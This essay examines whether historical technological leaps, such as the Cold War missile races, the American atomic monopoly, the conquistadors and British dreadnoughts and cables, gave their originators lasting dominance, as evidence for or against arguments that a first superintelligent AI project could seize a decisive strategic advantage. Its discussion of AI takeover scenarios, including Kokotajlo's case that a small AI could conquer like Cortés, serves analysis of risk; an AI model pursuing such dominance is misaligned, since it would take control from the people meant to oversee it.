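# Have historical technological discontinuities given their originators lasting, decisive advantages?

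## The argument from decisive advantage and the record of technological jumps

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive strategic advantage means technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term this way, asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could get so far ahead that it would dictate the future. The answer depends partly on facts about AI that nobody has yet and partly on history. People have made sudden technological leaps before, in ships, explosives, aircraft and missiles, and historians can say what became of those who made them first.

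Someone can hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Bostrom uses a separate term, "singleton", for what the holder might create, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, a single dominant AI, or even a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination can require much more than destruction, because the dominant party may need to be safe from every counterattack.

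The argument that the first project to reach superintelligence could dominate the world has four premises:

1. Progress takes a large jump.
2. The originator of the jump, meaning the inventor, firm or state that first makes the technology work, gains a lead over everyone else.
3. The originator can turn the lead into dominance.
4. The dominance lasts.

A technological jump can occur without giving any one party a lead. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different parties would be running the copies for their own ends. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a lead would bring dominance. He argues that a small group with better technology will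 still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology outweighs the group's small size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

Researchers disagree about whether the argument requires a jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably does require some large break in the trend. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that if progress as a whole becomes fast enough, a project that hoards its innovations could build a decisive lead without a jump in any trend. The historical record of jumps therefore bears more directly on the most common form of the argument, which assumes a jump, than on Kokotajlo's.

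### Why a lead of months might be enough

Bostrom starts with the speed of the "takeoff", his term for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strongly superhuman intelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, a slow one many years or decades, and a moderate one something in between. He then asks how far apart rivals in a technological race tend to be. His figures, which he describes as very approximate, come from six contests between the United States and the Soviet Union.

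| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months |

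The 36 months listed for the fusion bomb match the interval between the American test of November 1952 and the first Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955, but not the years listed beside the figure. The entry therefore depends on what counts as a fusion bomb.

Technologies once took far longer to spread beyond their originators. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after Chinese potters. Bostrom uses these cases to show that diffusion has sped up. They also show that a very long lead can fall far short of dominance, since silk brought China high prices abroad but no control over the buyers.

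In the Cold War races, the follower often benefited from spying and published work, and sometimes just from knowing that a thing could be done. Bostrom therefore expects a lead of a few months to a few years among serious competitors. Such a lead need not matter much when building up forces takes years, but it would matter enormously in a takeoff lasting days, since the front-runner would almost certainly finish before the second project's takeoff had begun.

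Bostrom extends the point to a takeoff of moderate speed. Suppose a project takes a year to reach strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before its nearest rival. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which most of the effort that improves the system comes from the system itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes at month twelve, while the rival reaches its own crossover only at month fifteen. Bostrom compares the two to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens when the first one passes the summit and starts downhill.

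The picture is based on the equation *dI/dt = O/R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the "optimization power" that people and the system itself put into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential, and a rival a fixed time behind stays behind by a fixed ratio. In Bostrom's second illustration, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (*R = 1/I*) and outsiders contribute a constant effort *c*, so the equation becomes *dI/dt = (c + I)I*. He sets *c* so that outside effort alone would double the system's capacity every 18 months. After crossover the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capacity has grown a thousandfold. A rival on the same curve, still six months behind, would by then have reached a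 little under four times its crossover level.

Bostrom offers these curves only as illustrations, and says that physical limits would eventually end such growth. The shape of recalcitrance, on which the result depends, was unknown to him. (It is also much of what divides Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who calls very fast self-improvement "FOOM", from his critic, the economist Robin Hanson.)

He gives another reason why a large lead might sustain itself. Followers normally benefit from imitating the leader, but one that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. The leader might also stop information from leaking or sabotage its competitors.

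None of the six races gave the leader a decisive advantage. The follower caught up every time, and the leader in one race was sometimes the laggard in the next. Bostrom uses the races to estimate the typical lag between two rich states that each badly wanted the same thing. The claim that such a lag could be decisive rests on the model of takeoff, not on any historical case.

### How often progress jumps

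Of the argument's premises, researchers have most systematically tested the one that progress takes a large jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and measures its size in years. In the group's example, some measure of a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

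Because the method subtracts the years that actually passed, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up would not count as a jump. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of at least 100 years is "large". According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher also judged in each case whether the new point departed clearly from an established trend, and the group called the jump "robust" if it did. This was needed because a point can lie far from a line through messy data without being very surprising.

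AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress in 20 of them, and at least one large, robust jump in 12. Ten events account for all the large, robust jumps: the pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons (roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive), the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor YBCO.

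Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained jumps, but the researchers had gone looking for them. They gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then chose among the candidates partly by how likely each seemed to contain a jump. An ordinary trend should be less likely to contain one, so AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper bound. It is loose because the group studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

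Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". On average they supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend. She also observes that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an originator's first success may matter less than the faster competition it sets off.

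### What the originators gained

AI Impacts measured heights, speeds, sizes and temperatures, and did not study who gained power. Its results still give some reason to doubt that power usually followed, because most of the jumps were in "features", which are good to have but are not the main point of a technology. The size of a ship is a feature, whereas the amount of cotton that one worker can clean in a day with a cotton gin measures performance, or how well a technology serves its purpose. Of all 88 discontinuities, 73 were in the 16 trends that tracked product features. The six trends that tracked product performance had only two, both smaller than a century of progress at the previous rate.

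The exact ratio deserves little weight, because six trends is a small sample and the 88 include many doubtful jumps. The direction of the difference still makes sense, since a builder can greatly improve a single feature by accepting higher cost, lower accuracy or less convenience, but those sacrifices reduce overall usefulness. World domination would require an even broader advantage.

Also, the size of a discontinuity measures the originator's advance over past technology, not its lead over rivals, who may be a few months behind on the same new path. Six of the ten events show how much the advance and the lead can differ.

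| Event | Originator | Jump | What the originator gained | When others matched or passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Isambard Kingdom Brunel and the ship's owners | About 400 years, ship size | Years of losses | After about 40 years |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The airmen Alcock and Brown | 351 years, crossing speed | A cash prize and fame | Next jump in 1938, by a German aircraft |
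| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | New York's port authority | Over 100 years, bridge span | A very busy crossing | 1937, Golden Gate Bridge |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Germany | 227 years, altitude | A weapon of terror with little military effect | 1942, Germany's own V-2 rocket |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Soviet Union | About 500 years, speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Prestige, a space launcher, a handful of missiles | About 1959, by the United States |
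| YBCO, 1987 | Its discoverers | 140 years, superconducting temperature | Scientific credit | Within about a year |

The longest lead belonged to the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier vessel. The British engineer Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but Grace recounts that there was never enough traffic on that route. On the Atlantic it could not match the speed of other ships. Its holds never filled, it was too big for ordinary repair docks, and after years of deficits its owners sold it in 1864 for use as a cable-layer. Its size record stood for decades because rivals had no reason to build a larger ship.

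The *Great Eastern* is also relevant to curves like Bostrom's second one. The 400-year figure is based on the assumption that ship size would grow linearly or exponentially. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace's impression is that not much happened for a while afterwards, and she wonders whether shipbuilders ran into a constraint that was not visible in the trend.

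Germany's Paris Gun is a similar case in which the originator was a state. It shelled Paris from 75 miles away and fired its projectiles 42,300 metres up, higher than anything people had launched before. The payload was small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could not hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a shot may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody thought it was worth the drawbacks. Germany kept the technology fairly secret, since it dismantled the guns and never handed over the complete one that the Treaty of Versailles required, but it still lost the war in the year it used them.

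The George Washington Bridge, which joined Manhattan to New Jersey, was useful from the start, but the benefit went to the people who crossed it. Its design followed a new theory, and its roadway was much thinner for its length than those of earlier long suspension bridges. Other engineers could read the theory and look at the bridge, and within six years San Francisco had a longer span.

The 1919 flight produced a jump in transatlantic speed because aeroplanes had gained enough range to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about the average speed of a record-setting ocean liner, but only for hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range for the next sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at 106 knots, they flew at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. This put them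 351 years ahead of the trend for ships, but barely ahead of the other crews preparing to fly for the same *Daily Mail* prize. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* also counts their crossing, made in a converted bomber, as a military jump, because it includes any craft that could have carried a weapon across, although nobody carried one across in 1919.

YBCO, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about 90 kelvin, lost its record much sooner than the *Great Eastern* did. Physicists had thought the prevailing theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 a related ceramic was found to superconduct near that limit. The discovery won a Nobel Prize and set off a rush among laboratories, many of which could pursue higher temperatures with similar materials. YBCO followed in 1987, and its discoverers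 held the record for about a year. By 1988 the record stood at around 125 kelvin.

The Soviet R-7 missile is the closest match to the argument about dominance, because a great power built it as a strategic weapon. Its first successful flight, in August 1957, cut the minimum time for sending a warhead between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Like the aeroplane, it crossed a threshold. A missile that coasts unpowered for most of its flight must be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. The United States was developing a similar missile, the Atlas, and first launched it that year.

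The R-7 was a disappointing weapon. Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis*, a study of Soviet missile forces, puts its range at 8,000 kilometres, so it would have needed bases in Siberia to reach American targets. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cancelled most of the planned deployments, and RussianSpaceWeb, a space historian's site, counts six launch pads in the whole country. Some months before the first Atlas was due to enter service, Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that, as far as American intelligence knew, neither side yet had an operational missile of this kind. Bostrom's table puts the United States first by four months, while other sources date the R-7's entry into service to early 1959, slightly ahead of Atlas. Either way, the two countries made this 500-year jump within months of each other.

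The launch of the satellite Sputnik on an R-7 in October 1957 also led the United States to review its missile programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes Air Force analysts who believed that there could be hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles at a time when there were four. The first practical Soviet intercontinental missile, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, was the later R-16, of which the Soviet Union had about 200 in service by early 1966. By then the R-7 was used mainly for space launches, and its descendants, the Soyuz rockets, still fly.

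## The atomic monopoly and the conquistadors as military precedents

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. People who think a technological lead can bring dominance often cite this monopoly and the conquistadors, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese who seized Mexico, Peru and a string of ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. The conquistadors brought down two empires with only a modest technical advantage. The United States extracted little from the Soviet Union during its monopoly, even though its technical advantage was enormous.

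### The American monopoly

The arsenal was small for most of the four years. The political scientist Scott Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers than the Department of Energy's official count in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, but in both series the stockpile stays below a dozen until 1947 and grows quickly from 1948.

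| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In 1947, U.S. military planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, but the armed forces lacked teams to assemble even the few they had, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Only 22 B-29 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb were available that year, according to an essay by Jacob Battle from West Point. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet cities and back, so an attack would have depended on bases abroad. By January 1949, the United States had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare.

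President Harry Truman had given custody of the atomic bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not the military. In July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the secretary of defense asked Truman to transfer them to the military. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) recounts that Truman told the generals at the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later, he announced that he had refused the request.

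Truman had expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Joseph Stalin expected the Americans to use it to pressure him, and decided not to give way. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, traces this policy to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Americans had hoped the Soviet delegation would be more pliable, but it was more stubborn, because Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite further demands.

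The United States also failed to get an agreement on the bomb itself. The Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put the world's atomic resources under an international authority and prevented any country from vetoing the punishment of violators. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the plan's inspections. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, attributes the failure of such early proposals to both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust.

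The atomic monopoly did not stop Soviet-backed Communist parties from taking over one Eastern European government after another, including Czechoslovakia's in February 1948. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy, although the Air Force had not modified these planes to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept West Berlin going through nearly a year of blockade. Fear of the bomb may have helped dissuade Soviet forces from firing on the airlift. Stalin eventually lifted the blockade, but he kept his hold on eastern Germany.

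Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union both more cautious and less willing to compromise. The bomb also gave the Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. That was a substantial gain, but it did not help the United States dictate terms in the Soviet sphere.

### Whether the advantage was ever decisive

Truman's restraint does not show that he lacked a decisive advantage, since a state can hold one without using it. The better test is what an attack would have achieved. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon study that question.

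The US war plan at the time, TROJAN, began with about thirty days of attacks on 70 urban target areas, mostly with atomic bombs. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, submitted by Harmon, Rice and colleagues in May 1949, assumed that all the bombs would reach their targets. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people, cause another 4 million casualties, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It expected that the Soviet government would not surrender and that most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, because the bombing would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages, especially of fuel, would weaken them later.

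The officers still thought the bomb extremely valuable. They considered it the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet capacity to fight, and they wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but regarded the predictions about Soviet morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle. The estimate of physical damage was probably too high, because it did not account for bombers that Soviet defences might shoot down. An Air Force general led the committee, so hostility towards bombing is unlikely to explain its conclusions.

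The next war plan, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, was based on the same view. According to Holloway, the planners expected to be unable to hold Western Europe. The Allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, build up their forces, and then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have imagined the war in much the same way.

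Some people nevertheless wanted to exploit the American lead before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. The most open official calls came after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed that the country consider "a war of aggression for peace", and the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying he would carry out an attack if ordered. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had then curbed such talk among officials.

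*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, considered preventive war as one of four possible courses and rejected it, partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also judged that atomic strikes alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It did not recommend blackmail either, noting that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force an agreement.

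By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that one of the most important secrets was that such a bomb was feasible, because governments had been reluctant to spend so much on something that might not work. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that secret. Soviet spies supplied much of the rest, about 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate, including very detailed information on the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. The United States and Britain had gained control of about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

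*Are you really in a race?* argues that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because of this espionage. According to Ord, the usual estimate is that it saved the Soviets one to two years. On that estimate, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years under perfect secrecy, still well short of the decade some American officials had expected.

One reading is that the American atomic advantage was never decisive. US planners' writings from the time support this for the years of the monopoly. They thought they needed 400 bombs when the official count was 13, and they still expected a long land war when they had 170.

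Another reading is that the advantage was becoming decisive and the United States chose not to use it. The official count of American weapons did pass 400 in 1951, and tests in 1948 had produced better designs, one of which released nearly twice the energy of the first bomb tested. If the Soviet Union had needed ten years to build a bomb, and American production had still grown as it did, the United States would have had 2,422 weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union none. The combined explosive power of those weapons was nearly 700 times that of the 1949 stockpile. It is doubtful that production would have grown as much, however, because the Soviet test and the Korean War were major reasons for the build-up. Even with such an arsenal, the United States would have found it much easier to destroy Soviet cities than to govern the country afterwards.

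American conduct just after 1949 also counts against the idea that a few more years of monopoly would have led to domination. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its third bomb only at the end of December 1949, so the United States still had overwhelming superiority when it went to war in Korea six months later. Holloway explains that officials studied using the bomb there but kept finding difficulties, because Korea had few good targets, attacks on China might have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed. The United States settled for an armistice in 1953.

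### Three conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo instead argues from the conquistadors' example that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and strategy only somewhat better than its opponents'. He infers that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, but warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

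The first case is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own capital, Tenochtitlan, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs then drove him out, inflicting heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and took the city.

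Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed and captured him, and ruled through him and later through puppets. The Spaniards needed another four decades to complete the conquest, and spent part of that time fighting one another. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He set out to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade, and captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, sometimes fighting enemies with more cannon than he had.

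Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely that three such men from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades, were all just lucky or brilliant. He also doubts that their equipment alone explains their success. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. The Spaniards had already practised in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs.

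Local allies present a problem for this argument. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up roughly one in every 80 to 200 soldiers on their own side, so the size of the Spanish force is a poor measure of the force that won. The war was largely between Mexican peoples, and the people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of Spanish diplomatic skill, and asks why local rulers did not instead exploit the Spaniards' quarrels and win. That is a fair question, but skilful diplomacy would have achieved much less against an empire whose subjects were content with it.

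Critics have challenged Kokotajlo more strongly on disease. Smallpox and other Old World infections killed a large share of the population of the Americas, who had no previous exposure to them. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, setting off a civil war that helped Pizarro. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, after Cortés had ruled through the captive Aztec emperor for months. He notes that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés still had to fight a huge army to take Tenochtitlan. He also argues that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

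This reply works better for Mexico than for Peru. A state that loses most of its people in a few years also loses commanders, harvests and its ability to organise, so its strength may fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo allows that disease may help explain how the Spaniards could betray their allies after the victory and dominate the region. This matters for arguments about lasting dominance because, although Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, the population that might have thrown it out was collapsing for much of the first century, for reasons that had nothing to do with Spanish technology.

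Afonso matters to Kokotajlo's case because disease did not help him, but he took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso wanted only ports, and that Malacca was a state in its own right with far more soldiers than the Portuguese had. He also says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates Afonso's success. Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year, so he never closed the Red Sea, and by mid-century merchants were again shipping large amounts of spice through it. The rulers of the great land empires nearby remained in power, and the Portuguese traded at the edges of their territory.

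### Gunpowder and European expansion

Historians disagree about whether military technology explains European expansion more generally. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) makes the best-known case that it does. He argues that from about 1500, European states developed low, thick-walled fortresses that could withstand cannon, infantry that fired in volleys, much larger armies, and sailing ships with heavy guns along their sides. These gave Europeans an important advantage overseas and helped them gain control of about 35% of the world's land by 1800, before most industrial weapons existed.

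The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), asks why Europeans went on improving these weapons for so long. He models war as a tournament in which two rulers can compete for a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory, and each pays a fixed cost *b* to take part. They then choose how much military effort to make, at unit costs *c₁* and *c₂*, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. In equilibrium the total effort is *P/(c₁ + c₂)*. If the second ruler has the higher costs, he will fight only when *P/(1 + c₂/c₁)² ≥ b*.

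Hoffman argues that rulers fight often and spend heavily when the prize is large, they can raise forces easily, and they are evenly matched. If one ruler can raise forces much more easily than the other, the weaker one stays out and the fighting stops. He adds that armies learn from fighting, so more effort produces better weapons and tactics. Western Europe's rulers were close enough in strength to keep competing for centuries, and they put most of their effort into gunpowder weapons, while Chinese emperors often faced nomads against whom cavalry was more useful. On this account, Europe's lead over other regions grew because no European state gained a decisive lead over the others.

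J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. The large, drilled armies of Parker's military revolution rarely went overseas, where Europeans usually fought in small expeditions. In the Americas they relied on allies and disease. In Africa and Asia they mostly deferred to stronger local rulers, who cared more about land than about the sea. The English East India Company fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon. Sharman dates European dominance to the industrial age of steam gunboats and thinks it was brief.

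Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) supports part of each view. He finds that European guns had surpassed Chinese ones by about 1500, but that Chinese armies quickly copied them and were roughly equal to European armies on land from the mid-sixteenth century to about 1700. In 1662 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan, and in the 1680s the Qing dynasty defeated a Russian garrison on the Amur River. Europeans kept an advantage in warships and fortresses. China fell far behind only after the middle of the eighteenth century, during a long peace that gave its rulers little reason to improve their armies. This fits Hoffman's emphasis on competition, but it makes a general European superiority in Afonso's time unlikely.

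The Chinese, not Europeans, invented gunpowder. They had written down recipes for it by the eleventh century, about two hundred years before Europeans learned of it. The Song dynasty pioneered the use of gunpowder weapons in war, but in 1279 it fell to the Mongols, who had adopted the same weapons.

No single European state had a monopoly on the later improvements either. Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, England and France all had similar guns and ships, and used them to take colonies from one another. A Persian army took Hormuz from the Portuguese in 1622 with the help of English ships, and the Dutch took Malacca from them in 1641.

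## How advantages from ships, cables and new industries spread or lasted

Steam power widened the military gap between Europe and Asia in the nineteenth century. It gave no European state a comparable advantage over its neighbours, because they all soon had steam engines. How long a lead lasted depended on what a rival needed to match it. Sometimes a rough description of the invention was enough, but in other cases the rival also needed factories, trained engineers, overseas bases or decades of experience.

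### Steamships and ironclads

In January 1841, during the First Opium War, the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship built in Birkenhead for the East India Company, helped British forces destroy a squadron of Chinese war junks near Canton. It needed only about six feet of water, so it could enter rivers too shallow for ordinary warships, and it could move against the wind and current. In 1842 steamers towed British sailing ships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. Within six weeks China signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade.

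Steam gunboats sometimes lost. In June 1859, Chinese gunners in the forts below Tianjin sank or disabled several of them and killed or wounded more than 400 attackers, and the British and French had to return with an army to take the forts from the land side. The advantage gunboats gave was also shared among the industrial countries rather than held by one originator. France used them in Vietnam, and an American squadron with steam warships forced its way into Tokyo Bay in 1853.

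China could buy steamships, and from 1869 it launched its own from a navy yard at Fuzhou, with help from French engineers. But in 1884 a French squadron destroyed most of the fleet at Fuzhou in less than an hour, while the commanders of China's other regional fleets sent little help. Japan did much better. It reorganised its government, army and schools after the Americans arrived in 1853, and in 1905 it destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Most of its warships were still British-made then, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). By the 1920s Japan could build ships as good as any navy's.

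Among the industrial powers, leads were much shorter. France launched the first battleship designed for steam, *Napoléon*, in 1850, and Britain launched its equivalent, *Agamemnon*, in 1852. In August 1860 France put into service the first ocean-going ironclad, *La Gloire*, which had a wooden hull under iron plates up to 4.7 inches thick. Britain had a larger iron industry and more shipyards, so the French lead lasted about a year, until Britain's reply, HMS *Warrior*, entered service. *Warrior* was much larger and somewhat faster, and its whole hull was iron. By 1862 each navy had sixteen ironclads built or under construction.

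Britain put HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship of its type, into service in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually carried four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first ship of the type, *Nassau*, entered service 34 months later, in October 1909. *Nassau* had smaller guns and an older type of engine, and Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany needed three to five years to match the British design as a whole.

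It did so despite poor preparation. German naval officials had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for his navy. He obstructed turbine research, and German yards kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Once Germany decided to compete, it could draw on its civilian industries. The steelmaker Krupp made six-inch armour about as strong as a British competitor's eight-inch plates, and the chemical industry improved the charges that fired the shells. By 1910 or 1911, several German companies could build modern turbines without foreign partners. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

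Britain still controlled the sea after Jutland, mainly because it had built more ships. It brought 28 dreadnought battleships to the battle, and Germany brought 16. Being first with the design may even have hurt Britain, since *Dreadnought* made Britain's large stock of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. Britain's lasting advantage came from money and shipyards, which it already had before 1906.

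### Britain's control of the telegraph cables

Inventors in several countries developed electric telegraphs in the 1830s, among them William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone in Britain and Samuel Morse in the United States. Land lines spread so quickly through Europe and North America that no country gained a lasting advantage from the invention. Britain gained its advantage by owning most of the undersea cables.

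The American businessman Cyrus Field promoted the transatlantic cables that AI Impacts counts among its large jumps, but British investors supplied most of the money and British firms made the cable. Britain had other advantages that a rival could not easily copy. Its merchants and colonial officials sent enough messages to keep long routes in business, and its colonies provided places to bring cables ashore. The best insulation for most of this period was gutta-percha, a natural plastic from trees in what is now Malaysia (Science Museum Group, *The legacy of undersea cables*). By 1896, British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships (ZME Science, 2010).

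The historian Daniel Headrick, in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), puts Britain's share of the cables at about two-thirds in 1892 and 56% in 1908, which suggests around 60% in 1900. A survey from about 1891, on the site History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, counted 120,070 nautical miles of cable, of which private companies, "nearly all British", owned 107,546, or 90%. The British share was smaller than that, because American, French and Danish companies also had long cables.

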